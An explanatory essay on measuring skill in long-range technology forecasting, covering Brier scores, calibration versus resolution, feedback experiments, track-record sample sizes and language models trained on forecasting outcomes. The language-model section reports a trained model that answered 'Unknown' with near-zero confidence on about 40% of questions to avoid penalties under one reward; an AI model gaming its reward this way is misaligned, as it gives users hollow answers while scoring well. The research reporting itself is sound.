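# How method, feedback and track records affect skill in long-range technology forecasting

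## What forecasting skill is and how it is measured

Long-range technology forecasting is the practice of predicting, at least ten years ahead, which technologies will exist, how well they will perform and when they will arrive. Governments use these forecasts to plan power grids and defence purchases, and funders use them to choose which research to pay for. Forecasters include engineers, scientists, expert panels, analysts who extrapolate past trends, and people who first became known for predicting elections and wars. Most readers can't judge the technical argument behind a forecast, so they have to decide how far to trust the person or procedure that produced it.

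The obvious way to judge forecasting skill is to check how earlier forecasts turned out, which puts long-range forecasters at a large disadvantage. Over twenty years, someone who forecasts one event a week, each a week ahead, gets about 1,040 results, while someone who forecasts a single event twenty years away gets one. A long-range forecaster can make fifty twenty-year forecasts at once, but the results will all arrive at the end, too late for her to learn from one forecast before making the next.

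A reader might trust a forecaster's method, the procedure she uses to get from evidence to a probability, such as extending a trend or starting from how often similar things have happened before. He might trust her because she works with fast feedback, so she soon finds out when she was wrong and can correct her habits. Or he might trust her track record, a complete, dated and scored list of her earlier forecasts. A weather forecaster has all three, so they are easy to confuse. Someone forecasting twenty years ahead may have one without the others. For example, an engineer may have a careful method but no track record, or decades of quick feedback from laboratory experiments but no scored forecasts.

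### Skill and evidence of skill

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, define forecasting skill as a tendency to do consistently well relative to others, across enough questions that luck matters less. A forecaster can have this tendency whether or not anyone has checked, but an outsider deciding whether to listen to her needs evidence of it. A forecaster today may be excellent at twenty-year forecasts without anyone, including her, being able to know it. Another may have an excellent record because of a few lucky guesses.

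Method and feedback are mainly possible causes of skill, while a track record is evidence of it. These roles can overlap, since a forecaster who studies her own record gets feedback from it, and a method can count as evidence if someone has tested it on other questions and scored the results. But an argument that a practice should improve forecasting doesn't by itself give an outsider reason to believe that a particular forecaster is good.

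### Forecasts that somebody can score

A forecast is checkable if people who otherwise disagree would agree, on the due date, about whether it came true. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) uses a clairvoyance test: a person who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) lists a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which passes this test. It also lists a 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988, which fails because "reliable" is too vague, a common fault in old technology forecasts. The forecaster also has to state her confidence as a number, because having half of her predictions come true is a fine result if she claimed 50% confidence and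 a bad one if she claimed 90%.

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it can be checked. A forecast counts as long-range when its horizon is ten years or more, which is also Muehlhauser's cut-off. Tetlock and colleagues had to wait until 2022 to score 25-year forecasts that experts made in 1997, and the final answers to the 100-year questions from the same exercise are due in 2097. A forecast that something will happen by 2050 can be confirmed before then, but it can't be proved wrong until 2050. If someone scored a batch of these forecasts in 2035 using only the questions already settled, every event in the set would have happened, and optimistic forecasters would score misleadingly well.

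A score also means little unless it is compared with that of a baseline, a simple rule such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues", on the same questions. Muehlhauser notes that a forecaster can collect a long run of correct forecasts by predicting that world population will exceed five billion, and can look well calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads.

How much skill a forecast appears to have depends on the baseline it is compared with. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, argues that the baseline should be whatever forecast one would use if the real one were unavailable, and that the long-run average is often too easy to beat. His example uses forecasts of European summer temperatures, which have been rising. When he replaced the long-run average with a rule based on the previous summer, the forecasts' advantage over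 the baseline shrank from 0.079 to 0.043 kelvin. Where a technology's cost or performance has followed a steady curve for decades, the fair baseline is a continuation of that trend, and beating a forecast of no change is little evidence of skill.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, complained that forecasters are tempted to game scoring systems by announcing something other than what they expect. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well.

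Many natural-looking scoring rules fail to reward honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, and her penalty is the absolute difference between her stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Her average penalty is 0.42 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does best to exaggerate. If the penalty is the square of that difference, her average penalty is 0.21 if she says 70% and still 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does best to state what she believes.

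### The Brier score

The squared gap, averaged over questions, is the Brier score. With N questions, a stated probability p for each and an outcome y of 1 or 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.25. Brier's original version added the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both answers, such as rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. Researchers who run forecasting tournaments often still use his version, and their scores for yes-or-no questions have to be halved before they can be compared with scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

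If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The first term comes from her error about the chance and is small for small errors; being ten percentage points off adds 0.01. The second term is unavoidable, and is 0.25 for an event with an even chance and 0.09 for one with a 10% chance. A mediocre forecaster who sticks to near-certainties can therefore easily get a better score than a perfect one who takes on uncertain questions. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) warns against comparing scores across different populations and settings. The safe way to compare rival forecasters is on the same questions.

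The Brier score can rate a forecast that rules out an unlikely event above one that overestimates its chance. If an event has a true chance of 10%, a forecast of 0% scores on average 0.01 worse than a forecast of 10%, while a forecast of 25% scores 0.0225 worse. *The problem with the Brier score* treats this as reason enough not to rely on the score when choosing between two forecasts. That seems too strong for ordinary questions, where few people say 0%. The objection is fair for rare and very serious events, where a logarithmic rule would be safer because it sets no limit on the penalty for a 0% forecast that turns out wrong.

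A single average also doesn't tell a reader why a forecaster did well. The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out a split in 1973, which Siegert restates:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

The calculation starts by grouping forecasts that have the same stated probability. Calibration error is the squared difference between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared difference between each group's share and the base rate, which is the share of all events that happened, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, and it depends only on the questions. Forecasters aim for low calibration error and high resolution.

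### Ten technologies and two forecasters

Suppose ten technologies might arrive within some period, and three do. Forecaster A gave each a 30% chance. A's penalty is 0.49 for each of the three that arrived and 0.09 for each of the seven that didn't, an average of 0.21.

Forecaster B gives 70% to four of the technologies, three of which arrive, and 5% to the other six, none of which arrive. B's squared error is 0.09 for each of the three that arrive, 0.49 for the fourth technology given 70%, and 0.0025 for each of the six given 5%. The average is 0.0775.

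| | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Forecaster B | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.135 | 0.0775 |

B's calibration error comes from being five points off in both groups. B gave the favourites a 70% chance and 75% of them arrived; B gave the long shots a 5% chance and none arrived. The resolution is 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.30)² for the favourites plus 0.6 × (0 − 0.30)² for the long shots, or 0.081 + 0.054 = 0.135.

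On calibration alone, A is the better forecaster. A gave each of ten technologies a 30% chance and three of them arrived, which is perfect calibration. But because A gave them all the same probability, the forecasts don't help anyone decide which ones to invest in or prepare for. A still needed some knowledge to say in advance that about three in ten would arrive. Brier's original example has the same numbers, with rain on three occasions out of ten, and he points out that a constant forecast of 30% would beat a constant 20% taken from climate records (0.21 against 0.22 on the 0-to-1 scale). The forecaster gets credit for seeing that the period as a whole is unusual, even if she can't tell which days will be wet.

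Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, go further and argue that calibration shouldn't be used as a test of expertise at all. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a mechanical procedure can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does and with no knowledge of meteorology. Expertise lies in grouping together cases that turn out alike. If the groups are good, giving them the wrong probabilities is a minor problem, because a reader who has seen enough of B's forecasts can learn to read 70% as 75%. Corrected in this way, B's ten forecasts would score 0.075. No such correction would help A. Zhu and Ebert make the same point about weather models, where statistical correction can repair calibration but can't improve resolution. However, both the mechanical procedure and the correction need a steady supply of past outcomes, which a person forecasting twenty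 years ahead doesn't have.

The split between calibration and resolution is also less reliable when the questions cover different topics. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, observe that a base rate makes sense for days of rain but much less sense for a list that runs from elections to share prices. In such a list, the base rate depends on which answer the organisers happened to list first, and the calibration and resolution figures change with it. Ten questions about whether a technology will arrive are similar enough for a base rate to make sense.

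### How much B's score proves

B's figures are correct, but B may have been lucky. If B had known nothing and picked the four favourites at random, the chance that they included all three arrivals would have been 1 in 30, so about one in thirty such guessers would do exactly this well. The figures also depend heavily on single outcomes. If one of B's three hits had failed to arrive, B's score would have been 0.1175, with less than half the resolution and seven times the calibration error. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the split, when computed from a limited set of past forecasts, overstates what relabelling could achieve. This applies to the 0.075 above.

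Adding questions reduces the effect of luck only slowly. Hoessly simulated a perfect forecaster, one who knows the true chance of every event, on sets of 300 questions. The score fell between 0.144 and 0.190 in 95% of the runs. For a forecaster whose probabilities were off by random amounts of up to 20 percentage points, the range was 0.156 to 0.203. These ranges overlap so much that, if the two forecasters answered different questions, a reader often couldn't tell them apart from one score each. Scoring both on the same 300 questions would help, because they would then face the same outcomes.

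Readers would also want to know whether these ten forecasts are all that B made. If B made forty and published only the best ten, the score is not evidence of skill, even if B is skilled. A track record therefore has to be complete and dated as well as scored.

### Domain experts and superforecasters

A domain expert is a person with professional knowledge of the subject, whether or not their forecasts have ever been scored. For a technology, that usually means the engineers and researchers who work on it. Tetlock and colleagues counted forecasters as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. They admit that this is crude and would have preferred something like doctors' board examinations. They also suspected that experts have career reasons to exaggerate the importance of their own subject. Atanasov and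 Himmelstein note that one can find experts by reading résumés, but finding skilled forecasters requires rigorously tracking accuracy. The overlap between the two groups therefore has to be measured.

A superforecaster is someone the organisers of a forecasting tournament selected for top accuracy. The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that from 2011 competed in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The project put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters, sixty people, into elite teams (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The term has since been used more loosely. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the criteria vary, and that recent work comparing AI systems with people often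 takes "superforecaster level" to mean the pooled forecasts of several professionals rather than the accuracy of one person. The original sixty were selected for their accuracy on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. In the two years that Mellers and colleagues describe, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most.

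## How feedback builds skill, and when it fails to

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project answered questions that stayed open for about a hundred days, so they found out several times a year where they had gone wrong. Many psychologists think people become good at judgement through this kind of correction. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that experience produces expertise only if it brings immediate and accurate feedback, and that feedback can be accurate only if the task is predictable. Nobody gets immediate feedback on a twenty-year forecast, but how much that matters depends on what feedback does for a forecaster and whether feedback on shorter-term questions can partly make up for its absence.

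### The learning loop

Feedback builds skill through a repeated cycle in which forecasters make a forecast, compare it with the outcome, diagnose the error and adjust their judgement. For example, a weather forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The next day, she compares the result with her forecast, preferably together with the results for all the other days on which she said 70%. If it rained on only half of those days, she looks for the cause, and may find that she has been reading too much into one kind of cloud. She then gives those clouds less weight and checks over the next few months whether the change helped.

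In 2026, an engineer might forecast a 40% chance that most new lorries sold in Europe in 2046 will run on hydrogen. She would have to wait twenty years for the outcome. By then oil prices, regulations and battery costs will all have changed, so she won't be able to tell from a single yes or no which of her assumptions failed. Even if she does work it out, the market may have changed too much for the lesson to apply.

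Luck makes outcomes hard to learn from even when they arrive quickly. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that the right answer to a forecasting question is a probability, but the forecaster only sees whether the event happened. Suppose the weather forecaster's 70% is exactly right. In a batch of ten such days, it will rain on exactly seven only 27% of the time, and about one batch in seven will have five rainy days or fewer. If she changes her methods after a batch like that, she will make her forecasts worse. She can avoid this mistake by waiting for the results of a few hundred forecasts, which the engineer can't do.

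Feedback is even less helpful for rare events. Suppose one forecaster thinks a certain kind of industrial accident has a 1% chance of happening each year and another thinks 0.1%. The chance of twenty years without an accident is 82% if the first is right and 98% if the second is right. Both will therefore probably see no accident in that time, and both can take this as confirmation.

Making many long-range forecasts at once teaches a forecaster less than their number suggests, because their outcomes often share a cause. If the engineer makes ten forecasts that all depend on whether hydrogen becomes cheap, and gives each a 50% chance, she already knows that nearly all of them will come true or nearly none will. She will look badly calibrated either way, even if 50% was the right number, and if all ten fail, she has perhaps one mistake to learn from. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane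 and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a forecaster who knows how all her earlier forecasts turned out before she makes the next one should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that knowledge, she should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards them as independent.

Vague wording also breaks the feedback loop, because a forecaster who can always decide that she was right has nothing to correct. Even carefully worded questions sometimes have to be annulled. Bosse and colleagues report that Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write and vet the questions, has annulled about 8% of them. They estimate about 4% for their own automatically written questions. Of the hundred that a human forecaster checked, three needed annulling, one because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. These questions ran for under three months. Over twenty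 years, an agency has much more time to stop publishing a statistic or change how it calculates it.

A forecaster can also change the outcome by acting on her forecast. The standard example is an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, retell the story from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who had it from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. The physician got fast, frequent and clear feedback, but he wrongly learned from it that his hunches were accurate. Technology forecasts can have similar effects. If an influential forecast of success attracts investment to hydrogen lorries, the forecaster may get credit for insight when the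 publicity from her forecast helped cause the success. A forecast of failure may drive investors away.

Finally, a forecaster can get good feedback and ignore it. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt that he understood each candidate and could tell how well they would do. He later named this feeling the illusion of validity.

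### Which tasks allow people to learn

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions go wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions are very good. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

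An environment can meet the first condition and still involve a lot of luck. Poker meets it, since good players reliably find bets with better odds even though they lose many hands. Picking individual stocks mostly doesn't, because if public information predicted a share's price, buyers would already have pushed the price to that level. Feeling certain about an intuition isn't evidence that it comes from skill, since people can't tell by introspection whether it does.

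Their article reviews studies that vary in what they can prove. In one favourable study, Klein and two colleagues interviewed the commanders of firefighting crews and found that they usually thought of only one course of action, checked it mentally and carried it out. Other researchers studied nurses who could spot dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive, and confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they did it, but interviewers drew out the cues they used, some of which were missing from the medical literature. However, researchers in this tradition usually pick their experts by asking colleagues who is good, so these studies are better evidence of how respected professionals think than of how often they are right.

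Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the two did about equally well in 65, and the humans did better in 8. Kahneman and Klein don't take this as proof that people are bad at learning, because they think people usually find simple and valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback. In their view, formulas do better where cues are weak because formulas apply weak cues consistently.

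Kahneman and Klein go too far, however, when they discuss long-range forecasting. Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts found that specialists were no better than attentive newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude from this that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". Experts might fail at a task because there are no regularities to find, or because they haven't found them yet, and their failure alone doesn't show which. Tetlock and colleagues reject the claim of impossibility, saying that the 2005 study concentrated on forecasts of one to five years and had no data on whether longer ones were futile. In their later analysis, which ran to 25 years, specialists did beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes in borders.

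Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, the kind of judgement that comes to mind without calculation. Their conditions give a good reason to distrust an engineer's gut feeling about 2046, but they don't settle whether to trust a calculation. A cost curve extended with a ruler can be informative even if the person extending it hasn't had twenty years of personal feedback.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, asked why psychologists who studied decisions kept finding incompetent experts while those who studied thinking kept finding impressive ones. He argued that they had studied different kinds of work. In his theory, competence depends on knowledge of the subject, personal traits, thinking skills, decision strategies and the characteristics of the task. He thought researchers had neglected the task. He found good performance among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges,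 chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. He then looked for features that separated the two groups.

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It keeps changing |
| They judge objects | They judge people's behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree |
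| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable |
| Others expect some errors | Others expect few errors |
| The task repeats | Each case is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem splits into parts | It doesn't |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

A twenty-year technology forecast belongs in the right column for change, predictability, uniqueness and feedback. It fits the left column better on some other rows, since a forecaster can often split the problem into parts (the cost of fuel, the cost of engines) and analyse past trends objectively. The list doesn't show how much this makes up for missing feedback, because Shanteau compared whole professions and the features tend to occur together. Livestock judges, for instance, have a repetitive task and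 also assess something that stays the same while they judge it. Some features may also result from competence, because a field has to understand its problems fairly well before anyone can build useful decision aids.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both of Shanteau's groups because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. An auditor may be reliable on unpaid invoices but much less so on signs of fraud. Good feedback on one task can also make forecasters overconfident about another. Kahneman had in mind financiers and intelligence analysts, who see the results of their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An engineer with thirty years of laboratory results may be in the same position when she forecasts technology for 2046.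 But Klein's impression was that engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their competence. He attributed this partly to the clear feedback they get and the direct consequences of their errors.

Hogarth drew a related contrast between kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked ones, where it is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) recounts his example of a kind environment, that of a meteorologist who knows how weather systems develop and has plenty of current information. His best-known example of a wicked environment is the typhoid ward. Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer later restated the idea in an abstract that Brooker (2019) quotes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*. They distinguish the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they use it, and call an environment kind when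 the two match closely.

This version of the idea is more a way of classifying cases than an experimental finding, but it is the most useful of the three for long-range forecasting. A forecaster who practises on hundred-day questions may learn, correctly, that things mostly stay as they are over that period, but the same assumption will serve her badly on a question about 2046. Longer horizons also require different arithmetic. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a nuclear war with a 1% chance each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war over a century is 63.4%. Even a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated on one-year questions could mistakenly add the yearly figures and get 100%, or average them and get 1%.

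### Weather forecasters and physicians

Psychologists often illustrate the value of feedback by comparing weather forecasters with doctors. The meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler studied American forecasters' rain probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s, and found that it rained about as often as the forecasters said it would. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a 2009 reprint of a 1981 article, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that doctors treating patients at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability that those patients had pneumonia.

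Weather forecasters get better feedback than doctors. They learn the next day whether it rained, while a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home. In Christensen-Szalanski, *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, doctors were more likely to order an X-ray when they thought pneumonia was more probable. So in ordinary practice, a doctor would tend to learn more about the patients she suspected of having pneumonia than about those she didn't.

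But weather forecasters and doctors differ in other ways too. Forecasters state probabilities every working day, and most doctors don't. Doctors, unlike forecasters, can also affect the outcomes they predict, because they treat their patients. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a doctor who is used to being cautious may give a higher probability of illness. Christensen-Szalanski found that most doctors had a cut-off probability above which they acted as though the patient was ill, but the cut-off varied a lot between doctors.

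Weather is also unusually predictable a day ahead. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) compared human forecasts of temperature and rain or snow with those of an operational computer model and a linear regression, a simple weighted sum of the available indicators. The humans beat the computer model and did about as well as the regression. Performance varied much more between tasks than between forecasters, and accuracy closely followed how predictable the task was. If a simple formula can match the experts, much of their success probably comes from having good indicators. Kahneman and Klein add that weather forecasters do less well with hail than with routine temperature and rain.

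The doctors were also better than the comparison suggests. They correctly treated some symptoms as more informative than others and appeared to use the base rate properly. Their probabilities were too high, but if they ranked the patients well, a colleague could correct the probabilities in the same way as forecaster B's. The comparison fits the view that feedback improves calibration, but there are too many other differences to tell how much.

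### Experiments that change the feedback

Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving similar people different feedback on the same task. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) put volunteers through eleven sessions, in each of which they gave 200 probabilities and then received comprehensive feedback. The volunteers improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern.

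Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the gains carried over only partly to other tasks, with modest improvement on several related kinds of probability judgement and none on two others. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train on quick questions and then make forecasts for 2046. It also suggests that the volunteers mostly learned one simple lesson, probably to be less extreme, which they could have learned from fewer than 2,200 judgements.

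*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared different kinds of feedback over four sessions of 55 forecasts each. Some forecasters received outcome feedback, which told them only what had happened. Others received performance feedback, which described their accuracy over many forecasts in terms of calibration, resolution or a related statistical breakdown. Calibration feedback improved calibration in a single step, between the second and third sessions. Outcome feedback had very little effect, and the other kinds of performance feedback were not much better. So forecasters may learn little from hearing every result unless someone also calculates their accuracy across many forecasts.

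Calibration feedback doesn't always reduce overconfidence. Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict from five facts whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly, but they rarely did. Their predictions were less accurate than the equation's, yet they were very confident in them. In two experiments, neither outcome feedback nor calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence. In a third, an enhanced form of calibration feedback did, and participants then used the equation more and made better judgements. Feedback may therefore help most by persuading people to rely less on their own judgement when a better method is available.

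None of this teaches people to tell one case from another, which Stone and Opel (2000) tested separately using slides of artworks. Some participants received feedback on their own judgements (performance feedback), and others received information about art history (environmental feedback). Performance feedback improved calibration but not discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the right answers. Environmental feedback improved discrimination but also made people more overconfident.

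This division is fairly good news for long-range forecasting. An engineer doesn't have to wait until 2046 to study how batteries and fuel cells work, which may help her see which technologies have better prospects. She can work on overconfidence with questions that close next month. But these experiments used tasks with quick answers, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found only limited transfer, so it is doubtful how much of the improvement would carry over to a twenty-year horizon. Training in probabilistic reasoning helps in a different way, because it teaches a method and doesn't depend on the person's own results.

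### Language models trained on outcomes

Human forecasters have to wait for events to happen before they can get feedback, which limits how much any experiment can give them. A language model, however, has no knowledge of what happened after its training ended, so researchers can ask it to forecast those events, score its answers immediately and adjust it. They can do this with tens of thousands of questions.

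In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, to make forecasts. They used other language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into roughly 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. For each question, the model produced eight answers, each with a probability. A training program scored the answers and made the model more likely to produce ones like those that scored well. The final run covered the whole set of questions five times.

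What Chandak and colleagues call a Brier score uses a different scale from the one used so far. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. A correct answer given with probability q scores 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scores −q². A model that always gives zero confidence scores 0, whether or not its answers are correct.

In one comparison, they trained the model on 20,000 of these questions and tested it on 207 others from July 2025. Its accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and its score from −0.009 to 0.086. Before training, the model scored slightly worse than if it had always claimed zero confidence. The accuracy gain was about six more correct answers, so the clearer improvement was in how well the model judged its chances of being right. Gains can be larger for a model that starts out weaker. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, gained 25 percentage points in accuracy on a separate test set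 of 302 questions.

The Llama model's accuracy and score both kept rising as the team trained it on larger sets of questions, whereas Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers stopped improving after one session. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the volunteers were practising how to state their confidence, while the model could also learn which answers tend to be right. But the contrast suggests that a quick plateau in people doesn't prove that further feedback is useless.

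The choice of reward also mattered. When the team rewarded only correct answers, the model was so overconfident that its score fell below zero. When they rewarded only the Brier-type score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because a correct but low-confidence guess on a hard question added very little reward. Rewarding both reduced this to about 4%. The team also preferred open questions to yes-or-no ones for most of the training, because a model can get half of the yes-or-no questions right by luck, and rewarding lucky answers reinforces bad reasoning in models as it does in people.

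Training on forecasting questions improved the model's calibration on general tests of science and factual knowledge, a better transfer than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers showed on some of their other tasks. But training only on open questions didn't help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and training only on yes-or-no questions helped very little with open ones.

The main risk with this kind of training is that the answers leak into the questions. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues first selected contained the answer. Training the model without removing these leaks made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training helped once the leaks were removed. Thorough filtering gave better results with 10,000 questions than leak removal alone gave with 30,000.

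Leaks can also come from the news articles that a model is given before it answers. Websites update old articles, and search engines rank pages using information from after the event, so the team used fixed monthly archives and included no articles from the month before each question's closing date. Newspapers sometimes report an event late, which makes a question look like a forecast when the answer is already public. For the test questions, the team therefore searched for the earliest date on which anyone could have known the answer. The model may also have learned some answers during its original training. Qwen3's developers gave no official end date for that training data, so it may have covered some of the events in the team's training questions. This is less of a worry for the test, which covered May to August 2025, because the developers had released the model in April.

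These precautions make it reasonable to believe that feedback improved the model's short-range forecasts. Because the news stopped a month before the closing date, the model usually forecast about a month beyond its latest information. Even during the four-month test, scores gradually fell as the questions moved further from the model's release. Its training questions were also very different from technology forecasting questions, since nearly 45% of the answers were people's names and another 20% were places.

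A model's scores can also improve without training on forecasting outcomes. Bosse and colleagues gave several general-purpose models the same kind of web research and no extra training, and asked them 1,499 yes-or-no questions that closed by the end of 2025. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.21.

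In principle, researchers could give a model feedback on twenty-year forecasts by training it only on text from before 2006 and asking it about 2026. They would have to keep two decades of later knowledge out of the training text, which is much harder than keeping out a few months. They would also have only one history of those two decades to test it on, and the outcomes of thousands of questions would share many of the same causes.

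For forecasts that can't be scored yet, Chandak and colleagues used a proxy score that measures whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. A model that gives an event a 60% chance of happening by 2028, for example, should give it a 40% chance of not happening. Their questions had closing dates up to 2028. In their main text, they report that training improved consistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but their detailed results show improvements of only 15% and 4%. On the check that compares an event with its opposite, the trained model did worse than the original by 46% and 37%. Even a large improvement would not show that the forecasts were right, since a model can give an event 60% and its opposite 40% when the event's true chance is 5%.

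## How many resolved forecasts a track record needs

A forecaster can learn from her track record, other people can use it to decide whether to listen to her or to someone else, and the public can use it to hold her to account. A weather forecaster learns from hers when she checks how often it rained on the days she gave a 70% chance of rain. The other two uses don't depend on her learning anything, but they require enough results to rule out luck. Choosing between forecasters usually takes far more results than exposing a bad one.

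Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance to each of twenty unrelated events and only fourteen happen. If each event really had a 90% chance, the probability of fourteen or fewer happening would be about 1%. Twenty results are therefore enough to show that she is overconfident, though they would rarely be enough to tell which of two good forecasters is better.

A public record can also be useful before any forecasts resolve. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as competitions on equal terms that reveal which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics. Entrants must commit to a number and a date, so a pundit who takes part can't later claim to have meant something else.

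### Telling two forecasters apart

Suppose two forecasters answer the same n questions about independent events, each with a true chance q. The first always says q and the second always says q + d. If a fraction f of the events happen, a forecaster who always says p gets this score:

Brier score = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The last term is the same for both forecasters, so the one whose probability is closer to f gets the better score. The first forecaster therefore wins unless luck moves f more than halfway from q to her rival's forecast, a distance of d/2. The standard deviation of f, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is √(q(1 − q)/n). The halfway point is z standard deviations away when:

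d/2 = z√(q(1 − q)/n), which gives n = 4z²q(1 − q)/d²

With z = 2, the first forecaster gets the better score about 98% of the time.

| True chance | Rival's forecast | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 384 |
| 60% | 80% | 96 |
| 1% | 10% | 20 |
| 10% | 1% | 178 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 197 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,956 |

Small differences in skill take many questions to detect, because halving the gap between two forecasters quadruples the number of questions needed. If ten events each have a 60% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% for each would outscore one who says 70% only 62% of the time.

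The table's figure of twenty questions to tell 1% from 10% applies only if 1% is right. If 10% is right, there is a 39% chance that no more than one of the twenty events will happen, in which case the forecaster who says 1% will still have the better score. An outsider doesn't know in advance which forecaster is right, so he should plan for 178 questions rather than 20. To tell 0.1% from 1%, he should plan for nearly 2,000.

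The formula also assumes that one forecaster is exactly right. If the true chance is 60% and the two forecasts are 55% and 70%, the midpoint between them is 62.5%. That is so close to the true chance that the better forecaster, who said 55%, needs about 1,540 questions to win reliably.

In practice, people who run tournaments use fewer. A Good Judgment Project participant estimates in a blog post, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, that telling consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes roughly 100 questions. This is close to the 96 questions in the table for a gap of 20 percentage points, so it is a reasonable rule for separating good forecasters from mediocre ones, but it is too low for ranking the best.

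### Related questions and unique events

These numbers are for independent questions. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

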